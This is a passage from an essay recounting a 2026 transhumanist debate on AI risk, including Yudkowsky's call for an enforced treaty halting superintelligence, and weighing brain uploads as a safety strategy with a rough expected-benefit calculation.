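On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, who co-edited *The Transhumanist Reader* with More, met online to debate AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account by a writer who calls himself "unapologetically" pro-AI and doesn't always make clear who said what.

Yudkowsky has changed his mind the most. In 1999 he told den Otter that trying to hold AI back was close to suicidal. He now says that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. He regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because companies train their models without understanding them. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a conventional war.

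This is close to den Otter's old position that somebody has to stop AI, except that governments would do it. Stopping AI has also become somewhat more practical, because the most advanced AI has turned out to need huge buildings. In 1999 Yudkowsky argued that people could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers, whereas uploaders would need a huge laboratory that nobody could hide.

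Max More stressed the danger of going without advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might help. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to the near-perfect safety Yudkowsky demanded. Vita-More said the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, yet "We're not aligned." Her point is fair about ordinary disagreement, but none of the four could overpower all the others.

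Max More told Giulio Prisco, another veteran of the list, that he doubted current language models would lead to superintelligence or soon cure ageing. According to Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, he also thinks that regulation and culture slow new technology down, and he still recommends cryonics. The progress that METR measured counts against his doubt about superintelligence, but much less against his other doubts, because a cure for ageing would still have to go through years of trials.

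### Uploads as a safety plan

The January discussion also returned to intelligence amplification. One suggestion was that if people can't make powerful AI safe, they could improve their own brains to keep up with it. Yudkowsky was sceptical. Den Otter and Sandberg had proposed much the same thing in the 1990s, and AI has since improved far faster than anything that connects to a brain.

When Schons began researching brain emulation, he mainly hoped it would make AI safer, but he is now less certain that it will because AI has advanced so quickly. The LessWrong post predicts that human-level AI will arrive well before uploads. It estimates that even with that AI's help, the first upload would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature and a careful team would scan at least one mouse before destroying a human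 brain. In 1999 Leitl had thought that uploading would be trivial for an AI.

The post finds only one situation in which faster progress on uploads might make AI much safer. Governments would have to agree to stop AI development, and the agreement would have to last just long enough for uploads to arrive. Let *h* be the chance per month that the agreement collapses, *T* the number of months needed to make uploads, and *d* the number of months that extra funding saves. The chance that the funding makes the difference is roughly

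h × d × e^(−hT)

This is highest when *h* is 1/*T*. The post estimates that $100 million spent now would save about 0.3 months out of twelve, which gives a chance of at most 0.9 percent. It uses 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure. It then allows a 1 percent chance that such an agreement happens and uploads are useful, and supposes that they would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The total benefit is

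0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

or three chances in a million. All of these inputs are guesses, and somebody who thought an agreement ten times as likely would get ten times the benefit. The small saving in time matters more. It follows from the assumption that advanced AI will quickly redo most of the work that people do now, so a long agreement that also kept AI out of brain research would make today's work much more valuable.

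*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that an upload would be an AI with mostly the right values, despite the risks of giving one person so much power and cutting them off from everyone else. But it expects the research needed to create one to do more harm than good. The worry that brain research will produce a brain-like AI first is much more pressing if the first human upload is still more than twenty years away, as Schons expects.
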